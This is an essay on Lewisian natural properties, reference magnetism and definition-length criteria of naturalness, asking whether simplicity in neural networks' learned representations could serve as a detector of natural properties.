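# Whether Simplicity in Learned Representations Tracks Lewisian Naturalness

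## The question, and what a detector of natural properties would have to do

Naturalness, as philosophers have used the word since the early 1980s, is the degree to which a property marks a real similarity or division in the world. The stock example compares green with grue, a property that Nelson Goodman invented in the 1950s. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before *t*. Before *t*, every examined emerald is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit two generalisations, that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue, but the two imply different colours for emeralds that nobody observes before *t*. People expect those emeralds to be green, but it is harder to say what is wrong with grue, since no observation so far counts against it.

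David Lewis's answer was that green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983) begins with a permissive notion of a property, now known as the abundant sense. Any class of things, however miscellaneous, is a property, and to have the property is to belong to the class. Any two things, whether perfect duplicates or nothing alike, share infinitely many of these properties and differ in infinitely many others, so sharing one doesn't show that they are alike. Lewis therefore singled out an elite of natural properties. Things that share them resemble one another, and these properties bear on what things can cause. The rest are gerrymandered, as in the example from *Crash Course on Naturalness* (Sider 2024) of being either a deer or a chair or a coin in Sider's pocket, which he contrasts with being a deer.

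Naturalness comes in degrees. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) ranked the class of silver things above the class of metal things, green things below both, and grue things lower still, though even grue ranks above the countless classes with no pattern. At the top are the perfectly natural properties, which Lewis expected physics to identify, such as mass, charge and the "colours" of quarks. Other properties rank higher the more briefly they can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Lewis's followers take the ranking to be objective. On this view, green would still be more natural than grue if intelligent life had never existed (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Properties*). Some philosophers reject naturalness as a projection of human concerns onto the world.

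Physics may settle which properties are most natural, but nobody has a working procedure for ranking those in the middle, where cats, money and harm belong. The question here is whether machine learning could supply one. A *detector* is a procedure whose ranking of candidate properties someone offers as evidence of their naturalness.

### Why usage is not enough

The ranking matters beyond metaphysics because Lewis used it to explain how words get their meanings. He was answering Hilary Putnam, who argued in *Models and Reality* (1980) that the total use of a language does not fix a unique intended interpretation of it. An interpretation assigns things to names and classes of things to predicates. Total use includes everything in the speakers' best theory and every measurement they will ever make.

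Putnam drew on a theorem of mathematical logic, but Lewis thought the core of the argument was fairly trivial, and a toy case shows why. Suppose a world contains two cats and two stones, and its inhabitants hold that there is exactly one cat, that everything else is a stone, and that no cat is a stone. Their theory seems false, since there are two cats. But if "cat" stands for the class containing just one of the stones, and "stone" for the class of everything else, then everything they say is true. Sider gives a general method for constructing such interpretations. Any consistent theory is true of some mathematical structure. If the structure has as many elements as the world has things, we can pair each element with one thing and let each predicate apply to the things whose partners it applied to in the structure. The pairing preserves every pattern of overlap and inclusion, so the same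 sentences are true. If the right interpretation is whichever one makes the theory true, then a consistent theory can be false only about how many things there are.

One might reply that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to say it. Putnam answered that this only adds a sentence to the theory, and "cause" is as open to reinterpretation as "cat". Lewis thought this was confused, because an interpretation has to conform to the constraint, not merely make a statement of it true. Lewis's reply seems right, but it defends constraints in general and leaves open which one fixes reference.

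Lewis doubted that the constraint was causation, which he thought mattered only where speakers' own descriptions bring it in. He took his constraint from G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists without being one. Some properties are by their own nature better suited than others to be what a word means, and this suitability, called *eligibility*, depends on naturalness. Lewis made eligibility a matter of degree, whereas Merrill had treated it as all-or-nothing. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making what speakers hold true and giving their words eligible referents. In the toy world, an interpretation is worse if it lumps two cats together with a stone, so the inhabitants can be wrong about the number of cats after all. Usage of "green" before *t* fits both green and grue, and the word means green because green is more eligible. "Grue" can still mean grue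 because Goodman defined it explicitly, and usage that emphatic outweighs grue's lower eligibility. Lewis left the terms of the trade-off vague and accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. The view that, other things equal, words refer to the more eligible candidates is now called *reference magnetism*.

### How much of this Lewis believed

Lewis warned that he was presenting the theory on Putnam's terms, and that he thought it would be better to begin with beliefs and desires and then move on to language. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, takes this warning seriously. In the theory of language that Lewis defended elsewhere, sentences get their meanings from conventions. For example, people try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining, and they expect the same of one another. Naturalness helps to fix the contents of beliefs and desires, and it extends the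 rules of grammar to sentences too long for anyone to use. Schwarz thinks Lewis could drop naturalness from both roles without great damage to the theory. Sider, who defends naturalness, agrees that the balancing theory was only a simple illustration. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride hold that Lewis endorsed it. In his reply to them, *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz (2019) concedes that there is evidence against his own reading in a later footnote, where Lewis describes some things as by nature more eligible than others to be referents.

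The exegesis matters here mainly because of a distinction Weatherson draws in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, where he takes a position between the two camps. On his reading, naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe, which limits the beliefs a charitable interpreter may ascribe to people and so, indirectly, what their words mean. "Usage plus naturalness" is then a good rule of thumb for someone who already understands most of a language, but false as a general theory. The naturalness involved is epistemic, meaning that it makes it rational to generalise from observed cases to unobserved ones without special evidence. Weatherson distinguishes it from metaphysical naturalness, which makes for resemblance and figures in laws. Colours, for example, are easy to generalise about but hardly figure in the laws. Being an electron does figure in the laws, but a person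 who has weighed one electron can safely generalise to the rest only if they already know that electrons form a natural kind. Because a learning machine is a device for generalising, what it learns easily bears most directly on epistemic naturalness, and inferring metaphysical naturalness from it requires a further argument.

Chalmers raises a different difficulty in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*. He argues that naturalness matters to reference chiefly where speakers already treat a word as a name for something natural. "Gold" refers to the element and not to the element together with fool's gold. The element is certainly more natural, but informed speakers also judge, on reflection, that it is what they mean. Where their judgments favour an untidy referent, naturalness seems to have no effect. "Europe" does not refer to a rectangle, even though a rectangle may be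 a simpler region. If Chalmers is right, even a perfect detector of natural properties would settle the reference of "gold" only in combination with facts about speakers, and would not help with "Europe".

### What a trained model contains

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers train it by giving it examples, measuring the errors in its predictions, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce those errors, millions of times over. When a trained network processes an image or a sentence, each layer of operations turns the input into a list of numbers, often thousands long, which is the network's *representation* of that input at that layer. These representations are called learned because the scheme for turning inputs into lists comes from training rather than from an engineer. Later layers treat inputs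 with similar lists in similar ways, so the scheme amounts to a way of sorting things.

A *feature* is a direction, neuron or other unit inside a model that responds to some property of its input. A neuron supplies one number in the list, and a direction corresponds to a weighted sum of several. If such a sum is high only when a picture contains something green, a researcher will probably label it a green feature. But if every test picture dates from before *t*, the sum is also high only when a picture contains something grue, so the evidence fits both labels. Lewis discussed the same problem in people, using Saul Kripke's example of "quaddition", an operation that matches addition for small numbers and gives 5 once any number passes a certain bound. Lewis conceded that a perverse interpreter can read whatever is written in a pupil's brain as an instruction to quadd. Pictures taken after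 *t* would separate green from grue, but some other gerrymandered property will always fit every input tried so far. So researchers already rely on naturalness, or something like it, to say which property a feature responds to, before they use the feature to measure naturalness.

Trained models might help identify natural properties because training is at least loosely similar to science as Lewis understood it. He thought that science discovers laws and natural properties together. Physicists, for example, posit quark colours in order to posit the laws in which quark colours figure. A model is trained to predict varied data with a limited number of weights. A variable that figures in many regularities helps with many predictions at once, whereas a gerrymandered one requires exceptions that use up weights without improving predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a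 suggestion by Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne that intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe are far likelier to have a word for triangles than a word for figures with three to five sides, none more than one and a half times as long as any other. We could test this suggestion by using separately trained networks in place of the aliens. The analogy with science is weak in one respect, because most models learn from what people choose to photograph and write about, which rarely includes properties like quark colour.

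### Three signals, and what they could be signals of

Those hopes suggest three measurable signs of naturalness. The first is short description length, meaning that the property takes few bits to specify in some code or programming language. The second is good compression, meaning that using the property shortens a description of the data. The third is recurrence, where models trained separately by different people have features that respond to the same property. The first two are easy to confuse, but a property can have one without the other. "Contains a number of atoms divisible by seven" is short, but knowing that a stone has this property doesn't shorten a description of the rest of the stone. A definition of a cat in the vocabulary of physics would be enormously long, but knowing that something is a cat allows good guesses about its fur, diet and heartbeat.

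It matters whether someone offers these signs as evidence of naturalness or as a definition of it. Lewis rejected the idea that properties are natural because they feature in the contents of our thoughts. He held that those contents are indeterminate until an independent distinction among properties narrows them down, so the distinction cannot come from the contents. The same objection applies to a definition in terms of what networks learn, because labelling a feature already favours some properties over others. A definition would also make the detector trivially infallible. If "natural" just meant "easily learned by such-and-such networks", no discovery about the networks' biases could count against the ranking.

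As evidence, a signal has to earn its place. It supports the claim that a property is natural only if it is more probable given that the property is natural than given that it is not:

P(signal | natural) > P(signal | not natural)

The size of the gap determines how much support the signal gives. A signal that every property in the training data would produce, gerrymandered or not, gives no support.

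Schwarz thinks Lewis dismissed subjective or language-relative substitutes for objective naturalness too quickly, and Weatherson allows that epistemic naturalness might depend on how humans in fact generalise. Someone who accepts either suggestion could take a middle position, on which facts about learners partly constitute the relevant ranking of properties. They would then have to explain why these learners count and others do not.

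### Four tests

A detector that someone offers as evidence should meet four conditions.

1. It gets the agreed cases right. Green should come out above grue, addition above quaddition, and being electrically charged above being charged and not part of a fish. These are easy. A harder pair, also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules above being a cappuccino. A network trained on holiday photographs might well reverse that order, and a detector that works only where naturalness and human familiarity coincide could be measuring familiarity.

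2. Its ranking does not depend on an arbitrary coding choice. In a language with short basic words for grue and its mirror image (blue if observed before *t*, otherwise green), it is green that needs the longer definition. If swapping one code for another reverses the ranking, the person who chose the code has supplied the answer.

3. Its ranking does not merely reflect the training data or the architecture, that is, the layout of the network's arithmetic. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a feature may respond to cows-on-grass, and a hundred networks trained on those pictures may all have it. Their agreement would then be a fact about the pictures.

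4. It gives a verdict where people disagree. Dualists about the mind may count consciousness among the perfectly natural properties, and some moral realists say the same of goodness. Physicalists like Lewis look to physics for the whole list. A detector that falls silent on such cases, or whose output shifts with settings that each side can adjust to taste, leaves the dispute where it was. Nobody can check its answers here against an agreed list, so any trust in them has to come from how it did on the other three tests.

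## Lewis and Sider: ranking properties by length of definition

Lewis proposed to measure how natural a property is by how long it takes to define. He needed some such measure because of an awkward feature of his theory of reference. The most natural properties, such as mass and quark colour, include some that nobody had a word for until recently, whereas people have long had words for sticks, cats and stars. If eligibility determines what words refer to, this seems backwards. Lewis replied that usage matters too, and that interpreting "cat" as a word for a quark colour would fit what people say about cats very badly. He added that the class of cats is itself moderately elite, because a chain of definitions connects it to the properties of physics. That chain is long, but far shorter than the chains leading to thoroughly miscellaneous classes.

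Two years later, in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he turned this remark into a criterion. One property is more natural than another if and only if its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties is shorter and less complex. The criterion is controversial even among philosophers who favor naturalness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them accept it at least as a rough guide.

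### The canonical language

Lewis could not rank properties by the length of their English definitions, because "cat" is shorter than "electric charge" even though charge is the more natural property. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, reconstructs the language Lewis must have had in mind. This canonical language has one simple predicate for each perfectly natural property and no other simple predicates. Williams adds an "auxiliary apparatus" for building complex expressions: "not", "and", "every", identity, variables and brackets, and perhaps also plural quantification and a word for overlap between things that share a part. A formula with one free variable *x* defines a property if, necessarily, a thing has the property exactly when the formula is true of it. Many formulas may define the same property, and the property's degree of naturalness is the length of the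 shortest one, so a lower number means a more natural property.

As a toy example, suppose that the only perfectly natural properties and relations are being charged (C), having unit mass (M), and adjacency (A). Williams suggests measuring a definition's length by counting its connectives, and we can count each quantifier as one too. In the table, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∀*y* means "for every *y*". We write "there is a *y* such that" as ¬∀*y*¬.

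| Property | Definition with "not", "and", "every" | Length | Length if "or" replaces "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| charged | C*x* | 0 | 0 |
| charged and of unit mass | C*x* ∧ M*x* | 1 | 4 |
| charged or of unit mass | ¬(¬C*x* ∧ ¬M*x*) | 4 | 1 |
| adjacent to something charged | ¬∀*y*¬(A*xy* ∧ C*y*) | 4 | 5 |
| adjacent to an uncharged thing that is adjacent to something charged | ¬∀*y*∀*z*¬(A*xy* ∧ ¬C*y* ∧ A*yz* ∧ C*z*) | 8 | 9 |

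The last row shows why only the shortest definition counts. A more literal translation of the English, with one "there is" nested inside the other, takes ten symbols, and moving both quantifiers to the front shortens it to eight.

Most of this ranking is plausible. The last property comes out less natural than the one before it, whichever language we use. But the second and third rows change places when "or" replaces "and". Only the order that makes the conjunction more natural is plausible, because things that are both charged and of unit mass resemble one another in two ways, whereas a charged thing and a thing of unit mass may have nothing in common. If the language has both "and" and "or", the two properties tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* make the general point that the final ranking may depend a good deal on which methods of constructing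 complex predicates we allow. So the measure has trouble with the second of the four tests, that a ranking should not depend on an arbitrary coding choice, even when everyone agrees on which properties are perfectly natural.

### Sider's structure

The problem gets worse if anyone may add connectives at will. Suppose somebody introduces a twenty-five-place connective that forms a true sentence for some random-looking selection of the 2²⁵ (about 34 million) ways twenty-five sentences can be true or false. A property gerrymandered out of twenty-five basic predicates then needs only one connective, the same as being charged and of unit mass. With a connective for every such pattern, all these compounds would tie in the ranking. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, concludes that Lewis must restrict the connectives, and that this restriction should be objective, like the restriction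 on predicates. Perhaps there are universals of conjunction and negation but none that corresponds to the twenty-five-place connective.

Sider has developed this idea furthest. In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), he applies the distinction between natural and unnatural to what every kind of expression stands for, including quantifiers and connectives, and he calls the extended notion "structure" instead of naturalness. One can ask whether conjunction is structural just as one can ask whether charge is, and neither question is about words. The ideal measuring language, which Williams calls "Ontologese", using Sider's term, is then one in which every term, logical or not, stands for something perfectly natural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sider holds that "and" or "or" is structural, that "some" or "every" is, that structure itself is, and that necessity is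 not.

The first of these claims does not settle the toy ranking. The third column of the table is right if conjunction is structural and disjunction is not, and the fourth is right if the reverse is true. Sider holds that the question has an objective answer but does not explain how to find it. It is hard to see what experiment would help, since a physicist can state any theory equally well with either connective.

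Still, Sider's extension helps with two problems that Lewis's version cannot solve. On Lewis's version, identity and overlap score zero merely because they belong to the auxiliary apparatus, so they are highly eligible referents even though nobody has listed them as perfectly natural properties. Williams offers Sider's view to anyone uneasy about this. The second problem is explaining what gives logical words their meanings. Lewis complained that Putnam treated the vocabulary of elementary logic as already understood, without explaining why it was special or how it got its reference. But the simple theory on which usage and eligibility together fix reference has the same gap, and *Lewis on magnetism* argues that this theory cannot work unless something holds the meanings of the logical words fixed. If conjunction is itself more natural than its rivals, eligibility can help to explain why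 "and" means conjunction.

### Properties with no finite definition

The toy properties all have short definitions, but green may not have a finite one. In *Sparseness, Immanence, and Naturalness*, Sider (1995) raised the worry that many of the properties we want to compare have only infinite definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. For example, surfaces with a great many different physical constitutions are green, and if no finite formula covers them all, a definition of green would have to be an infinite list of possibilities. The same goes for grue. Both definitions would then be infinitely long, and the criterion would rank green and grue as equally natural.

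Infinite definitions may occur even in physics. Lewis thought of perfectly natural properties as highly specific, like having a mass of exactly 3.12 grams. Having a mass between 3.12 and 4.03 grams then means having one of infinitely many specific masses, and so does having any mass at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by John Hawthorne that Lewis must either count some relations of mass as perfectly natural, such as one thing's being as massive as two others put together, or keep the specific masses and give up measuring naturalness by length.

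A counting argument shows that few properties can have finite definitions. With *v* symbols there are at most *v*ⁿ expressions of length *n*, so every finite expression can in principle be put in a single list, shortest first. (The expressions can still be listed if there are infinitely many basic predicates, provided the predicates can be listed.) But if the world contains infinitely many things, there are more classes of those things than expressions on the list. All but a tiny minority of properties in the abundant sense therefore have infinite complexity. Lewis would want this result for gerrymandered properties, but the worry is that being green and being a cat also have infinite complexity.

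By 2011 Sider was optimistic that the properties we care about do have finite definitions. But in section 7.11.1 of *Writing the Book of the World* he suggests that relative naturalness also depends on factors other than length. One is whether a property "figures into simple and strong generalizations", as being a cat presumably does, however long its definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would make relative naturalness contingent, because different generalisations hold in different possible worlds, whereas Lewis held that a property is natural or unnatural without reference to any particular world. Gómez Sánchez, whose proposal is discussed in the next section, goes further than Sider and holds that some properties are more natural than others whose definitions are strictly simpler.

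Sider's optimism may be right, but nobody has produced a microphysical definition of a cat, and Williams admits to having no real idea what one would look like even for shoes or string. Outside toy examples, then, no one can compute the lengths of definitions and compare them with a trained model's ranking, even if length may be the correct account of what a detector ought to detect.

### From properties to whole interpretations

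The theory of reference requires a ranking of interpretations as well as properties. An interpretation assigns a property to every predicate in the language, and some of those properties may have short definitions while others have long ones. Williams proposes adding up the lengths of the definitions, so that the interpretation with the smallest total is the most eligible.

He gives an example to show that ordering properties by naturalness, without numbers, would not be enough. Take a language with three predicates, "rock", "tree" and "human", and three interpretations, A, B and C. For "rock", A assigns the most natural property, B the next and C the least natural. For "tree" the order is B, C, A, and for "human" it is C, A, B. Then A does better than B on two words out of three, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two, so counting words produces a circle. Definition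 lengths avoid this because one can add them. Lewis therefore has a reason to keep definitions in the theory, even though some of his followers would prefer to treat "more natural than" as a notion that needs no analysis. Adding lengths also makes infinite definitions important, because a single one makes an interpretation's total infinite, and all interpretations with infinite totals tie.

Williams uses Lewis's account of laws of nature to explain why a sum of lengths should have anything to do with meaning. On that account, the laws belong to the system of truths about the world that best combines simplicity with strength, and simplicity depends partly on having few and short axioms. But any theory T can be replaced by the single short axiom "Something is F" if we introduce a predicate F for the property of being such that T holds. Lewis ruled this out by requiring that the basic predicates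 in the axioms stand for perfectly natural properties.

An interpretation of a language is a theory too, with axioms such as "'cat' applies to a thing if and only if it is a cat". To judge its simplicity by the same standard, we must replace the last word of each axiom with a definition in the canonical language. The theory's length is then the sum of the lengths of these definitions, plus some constant material. So eligibility is just simplicity, applied to theories of what words mean, and a theorist who already prefers simple theories doesn't need a separate principle to favour natural referents. Williams allows that a more sophisticated measure, such as Kolmogorov complexity, might replace counting connectives, but he doesn't expect this to change anything essential.

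### An interpretation built from numbers

Williams states the proposal in its strongest form, grants Lewis that every relevant property has a finite definition, and asks whether the correct interpretation then ranks highest.

Ranking properties by length of definition favors the intended interpretation over its best-known rivals. Suppose someone claims that "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "Taj Mahal" refers to Billy. To compensate, let "runs" apply to a thing if and only if its *image* runs, where Billy and the Taj Mahal are each other's images and everything else is its own image. "Billy runs" is now about the Taj Mahal, and it is true if and only if the Taj Mahal's image, Billy, runs. With similar changes to the other predicates, every sentence keeps its truth value. Fit with usage therefore can't rule out this interpretation, but length of definition can, because the new property is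 defined in terms of the old one. If the shortest definition of running has *n* symbols, defining "has an image that runs" by the general recipe takes at least *n* + 1.

This is a good reply to someone who has only the recipe, but it doesn't prove that a permuted property never has some other definition as short as the original's. Williams mentions the complex numbers, where swapping the two square roots of −1 throughout preserves every algebraic truth, and universes that repeat themselves, so that each thing has a twin elsewhere. He thinks Lewis could accept a little indeterminacy in cases like these.

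A different rival makes more trouble because its construction does not start from the ordinary interpretation. Putnam's argument already relied on the fact that every consistent theory has a model, an interpretation that makes it true. Leon Henkin's 1949 proof of this fact for elementary logic shows how to construct one. Williams illustrates the method with a theory that contains only two sentences, "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog". We first add a name for an example of each, say "Fido" for the dog and "Betsy" for the non-dog. We then choose any two objects, such as the numbers 0 and 1, and let "Fido" refer to 0, "Betsy" refer to 1, and "dog" apply only to 0. Both sentences are true on this interpretation, even though it involves no dogs.

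The same method applies to a community's platitudes, the claims its members find too obvious to question. Suppose these platitudes are consistent and leave open how many things there are, so that we can add "there are exactly *n* things" for some suitable *n* without contradiction. Henkin's construction then gives a model whose objects are the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1. We can specify a one-place predicate by listing the numbers it applies to, of which there are at most *n*, and a two-place predicate such as "is larger than" by listing at most *n*² pairs. With finitely many predicates, the whole interpretation has a specification of some finite length *m*. We may also have to spell out arithmetical terms in canonical vocabulary, but that adds a fixed amount to the length.

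The length of the ordinary interpretation depends on microphysics, whereas *m*, though enormous, does not. A world could be just like ours from the quarks up, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles. On Lewis's view, its perfectly natural properties would be those of the smaller particles, so every definition of an ordinary property would have to go down one more level. Other worlds could have still more layers. Even if each layer added only one symbol to the definition of a cat, enough layers would make the ordinary interpretation longer than *m*. In such a world, which Williams calls *Pythagorean*, the two interpretations fit the platitudes equally well and the one built from numbers is simpler. The inhabitants look and behave exactly as we do, yet by Lewis's theory their word "cat" does not refer to cats. Williams claims only that the numerical interpretation is better than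 every sensible one, not that it is the best of all. Whichever interpretation is best will therefore be wildly unintended.

Putnam's argument threatened to leave reference undetermined, but if length of definition settles reference, it may be determinate and wrong. It is hard to believe that what people mean by "cat" depends on how many layers of particles lie beneath the quarks. It is even harder to rule out that we live in a Pythagorean world, because the numerical interpretation and any definition of a cat in terms of quarks are both very long, and no one knows which is longer.

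### Replies to Williams

When Williams presented the paper, Timothy Bays pointed out that the argument requires platitudes that could be true of a finite world, but the model comes from arithmetic, and anyone who accepts arithmetic believes in infinitely many things. If the platitudes include arithmetic, no finite list will do. Williams concedes that the argument may therefore fail to persuade people that their own words refer to numbers. But we can accept arithmetic and apply the argument to another community that is agnostic about it. That seems enough, because a theory of reference has a problem if it implies that people who are agnostic about numbers might be talking only about numbers.

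John Hawthorne asked whether a world could contain quarks if they were made of smaller particles. If being a quark is perfectly natural in our world but not in that one, naturalness varies between worlds, which Lewis denied. Williams can avoid the issue by supposing that the deeper worlds contain different properties that play the same roles as ours. Whichever property plays the role of being human then needs a longer definition in each successive world.

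A more promising reply is to reject Lewis's assumption that perfectly natural properties occur only at the most fundamental level. If some of them belong to chemistry or biology, definitions can stop there, and adding levels underneath no longer makes them longer. Williams thinks this is a large metaphysical commitment to take on for the sake of a theory of meaning. He would prefer a less demanding but still objective way to separate the interesting large-scale properties from the gerrymandered ones, without appealing circularly to what people think or mean, and he leaves others to find it. A ranking taken from a machine-learning model trained on human writing would have difficulty avoiding that circularity, because the model learns from people who already mean something by their words.

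One can also change the other half of the theory. So far an interpretation has only had to make the platitudes true, as in the simplified version that Lewis used against Putnam. In his fuller theory, the correct interpretation also depends on what people conventionally use each sentence to convey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the fuller theory deals with an objection that Hawthorne developed from a case of Williams's. Suppose that some distant planet matches our beliefs about Earth slightly better than Earth does. On the simplified theory, all our names might refer to things on that planet, since that interpretation would make more of what we say true and the referents would be just as eligible. On the fuller theory they do not, because we have no specific beliefs about distant planets and don't expect one another to have any.

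The numerical interpretation seems open to the same reply. People say "there is a cat on the mat" to convey something that might have been false, whereas facts about which numbers are on a list could not have been otherwise. Letting "cat" apply to different numbers in different possible worlds might fix this, but a rule for doing so correctly would apparently have to specify which worlds have cats on mats, which would bring back the long definition. The interpretation would then depend on the ordinary one and lose its advantage in length.

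Williams says it isn't obvious whether the theory based on conventions escapes every analogous argument. Lewis himself thought that starting with beliefs and desires would only relocate Putnam's problem, because something still has to determine what the beliefs are about. His answer to that also relies partly on eligibility, so if length of definition is a bad measure of eligibility, the fuller theory has the same fault.

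### Spread and scatter

Lewis also modelled naturalness without counting symbols. In a 2001 paper, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he developed a model in which two factors make a property less natural. *Spread* is the greatest dissimilarity between any two of its instances, and *scatter* is the way things that lack the property are interspersed among things that have it. He denied that these two factors fully determine naturalness.

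Both factors assume that dissimilarity behaves like distance. Write *d*(*x*, *y*) for the dissimilarity between *x* and *y*. Nothing is at any distance from itself, the distance from *x* to *y* equals the distance from *y* to *x*, and going by way of a third thing is never shorter than going direct:

*d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) + *d*(*y*, *z*)

The spread of a property P is then the largest value of *d*(*x*, *y*) where *x* and *y* both have P. Suppose a row of paint samples, numbered 0 to 10, passes gradually from green to blue. If samples 0 to 4 are green, being green has a spread of 4 and no scatter. The class that contains only samples 0, 1, 9 and 10 has a spread of 10, and seven samples outside the class lie between its members. Grue also has a wide spread and some scatter, because its instances include both green and blue samples, and unobserved green samples, which aren't grue, lie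 among them.

Other philosophers have proposed related measures. Graham Oddie, drawing on work by Peter Gärdenfors, holds that a predicate stands for a genuine property if and only if it picks out a *convex* region of a space in which distances represent dissimilarity. A region is convex if it contains everything that lies directly between any two of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the option of measuring the gap between a class and its complement by the distance between their closest members.

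None of these measures requires a definition of green in terms of quarks, so they can give finite scores where length of definition may not. They are also easy to apply to a neural network's representations, because one can calculate the distance between any two lists of numbers and see how compact a category is. But these distances depend on the network, and Lewis needs dissimilarities that hold independently of any learner. He can't define the dissimilarity between two things by adding up the naturalness of all the properties that one has and the other lacks, because the definition would be circular if naturalness depended on spread.

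Compactness and length also disagree in some easy cases. Intersecting at 90 degrees is more natural than intersecting at 87 degrees, and it has a shorter definition, since two lines cross at 90 degrees when all four angles between them are equal. But each property occupies a single point on a scale of angles, so they are equally compact. Compactness is also not much use for identifying the perfectly natural properties. Lewis needs enough of these to describe the world completely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it would be surprising if several properties tied exactly for first place on any measure based on similarity. Compactness could at most rank the less natural properties.

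Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, suggest a way to think about such conflicts. Philosophers have given naturalness many jobs, including accounting for similarity, laws and reference, and it is an open question which of these jobs a single ranking could do. The two measures agree on some pairs of properties. For example, being negatively charged is more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon, and it has both the shorter definition and the less varied instances. The measures give different rankings for right angles, and a model whose internal distances matched Lewis's dissimilarities perfectly would still not show what is special about 90 degrees.

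## Natural properties above physics: laws, patterns and compression

Most words, including value words such as "harm", stand for properties far above microphysics, where Lewis's criterion of definition length gives its worst results. Schwarz, in *On Gomez Sanchez on naturalness and laws*, compares red with the property of having negative unit charge or a mass of one kilogram unless there is something with positive unit charge less than ten metres away. The second property is absurd, but its definition is short because it mentions only charge, mass and distance. A definition of red in the same terms would have to cover every physical constitution that a red surface can have. The criterion therefore makes red much less natural than the second property, and Schwarz concludes that it is "a terrible idea".

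An argument in Gómez Sánchez's *Naturalness by Law* suggests that such cases are not rare. Creatures with very different physical make-ups can be in pain. Even if only finitely many physical conditions amount to pain, so that we can define pain by listing them with "or" in between, striking two of them off the list makes the definition shorter. By Lewis's criterion, the truncated property is then more natural than pain, although it arbitrarily leaves out, say, octopuses. Defining pain by its typical causes and effects doesn't help, because we can strike items off that list as well. The truncated property also fits most of what people say about pain, so Lewis's theory of reference implies that "pain" may well mean the truncated property. The same problem can arise for other properties. If the things that harm people are as physically varied as the things that hurt them, a definition of harm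 that omits one kind of injury will be shorter than the correct one, and the property it defines will count as more natural than harm.

Gómez Sánchez objects to treating the naturalness of pain and red as a brute fact, because we can often explain why a property is natural. Water molecules resemble one another because each consists of two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom. If being a water molecule were natural as a brute fact, the resemblance would have a second, unrelated explanation. She proposes that a property is natural if it figures in a law of nature, including the laws of chemistry, biology and psychology. The difficulty is to say what a law is without already using naturalness.

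### Lewis's laws and the predicate F

Lewis's best-system account of laws, which *Accept No Substitutes* (Sider 2025) sets out, compares sets of true sentences, each of which contains everything that follows logically from its members. A set is simple if it has short axioms, and strong if it rules out many ways the world might have been. For example, "Everything is identical to itself" is simple but rules out nothing, while a list of the state of every point in space and time rules out nearly everything but is extremely long. The laws belong to the set that best balances simplicity and strength.

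As the previous section mentioned, a well-chosen predicate can shorten any theory to one axiom, and this undermines the competition between systems. Let F apply to everything in possible worlds exactly like ours, and to nothing in any other world. "Everything is F" is about as short as an axiom can be, and it rules out every possibility except the actual one. It therefore wins the competition, and every truth becomes a consequence of the laws, including how many cherries grew in Kent last year. To prevent this, Lewis admitted only systems whose predicates all stand for perfectly natural properties.

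Gómez Sánchez shows that we can't avoid appealing to naturalness just by banning predicates that, like F, never apply to some things in a world and not to others. Suppose that the only law of our world is Newton's equation, force equals mass times acceleration. Let a thing's "schmass" be its mass, except in Newtonian worlds that contain just two particles, where it is the square root of the mass. Schmass varies from thing to thing, as mass does, so the ban doesn't exclude it. "Force equals schmass times acceleration" is as short as Newton's equation and as accurate, because our world contains more than two particles. It is also slightly stronger, since it excludes some two-particle worlds that Newton's equation allows. Rules about grammar don't solve the problem either. Using the kind of construction that Putnam used against realism, Sider proves that, under very weak conditions, we can reinterpret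 the predicates of any consistent theory so that it is true only in our world, without changing a symbol.

So the competition needs some restriction on vocabulary. But Lewis's restriction also excludes "raven", "hungry" and every other word of the higher-level sciences, and a theory of laws that excludes those words can't explain why the properties they refer to are natural.

### Building the laws in stages

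Gómez Sánchez lifts the ban. Her systems may use any predicates they can define, but a system counts as less simple the longer those definitions are. "Everything is F" is a short axiom, but the definition of F is enormous. Newton's equation counts as simpler than its schmass counterpart for the same reason. She also wants far more laws than Lewis did, perhaps enough to fill a library, and she lets them have exceptions, so accuracy becomes a third virtue to balance against simplicity and strength. "Spinach is iron-rich" could be a law in this sense. Only the axioms of the best system count as laws, because any law entails countless sentences that mention grue.

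If every definition had to be written in the language of physics, the definitions of pain and red would still be too complex. She therefore repeats the competition, using a different language for the definitions each time.

1. At the first stage, definitions use only predicates for fundamental properties, which are roughly Lewis's perfectly natural ones. The axioms of the winning system are the level-1 laws.
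2. At the second stage, definitions may also use every predicate that appears in the level-1 laws, and a new predicate meaning "is a level-1 law". A second system wins under these easier terms.
3. Each later stage adds the vocabulary of all the earlier winners, and a predicate that covers their laws. The process has no last stage, and a sentence is a law if it is an axiom of the winner at any stage.

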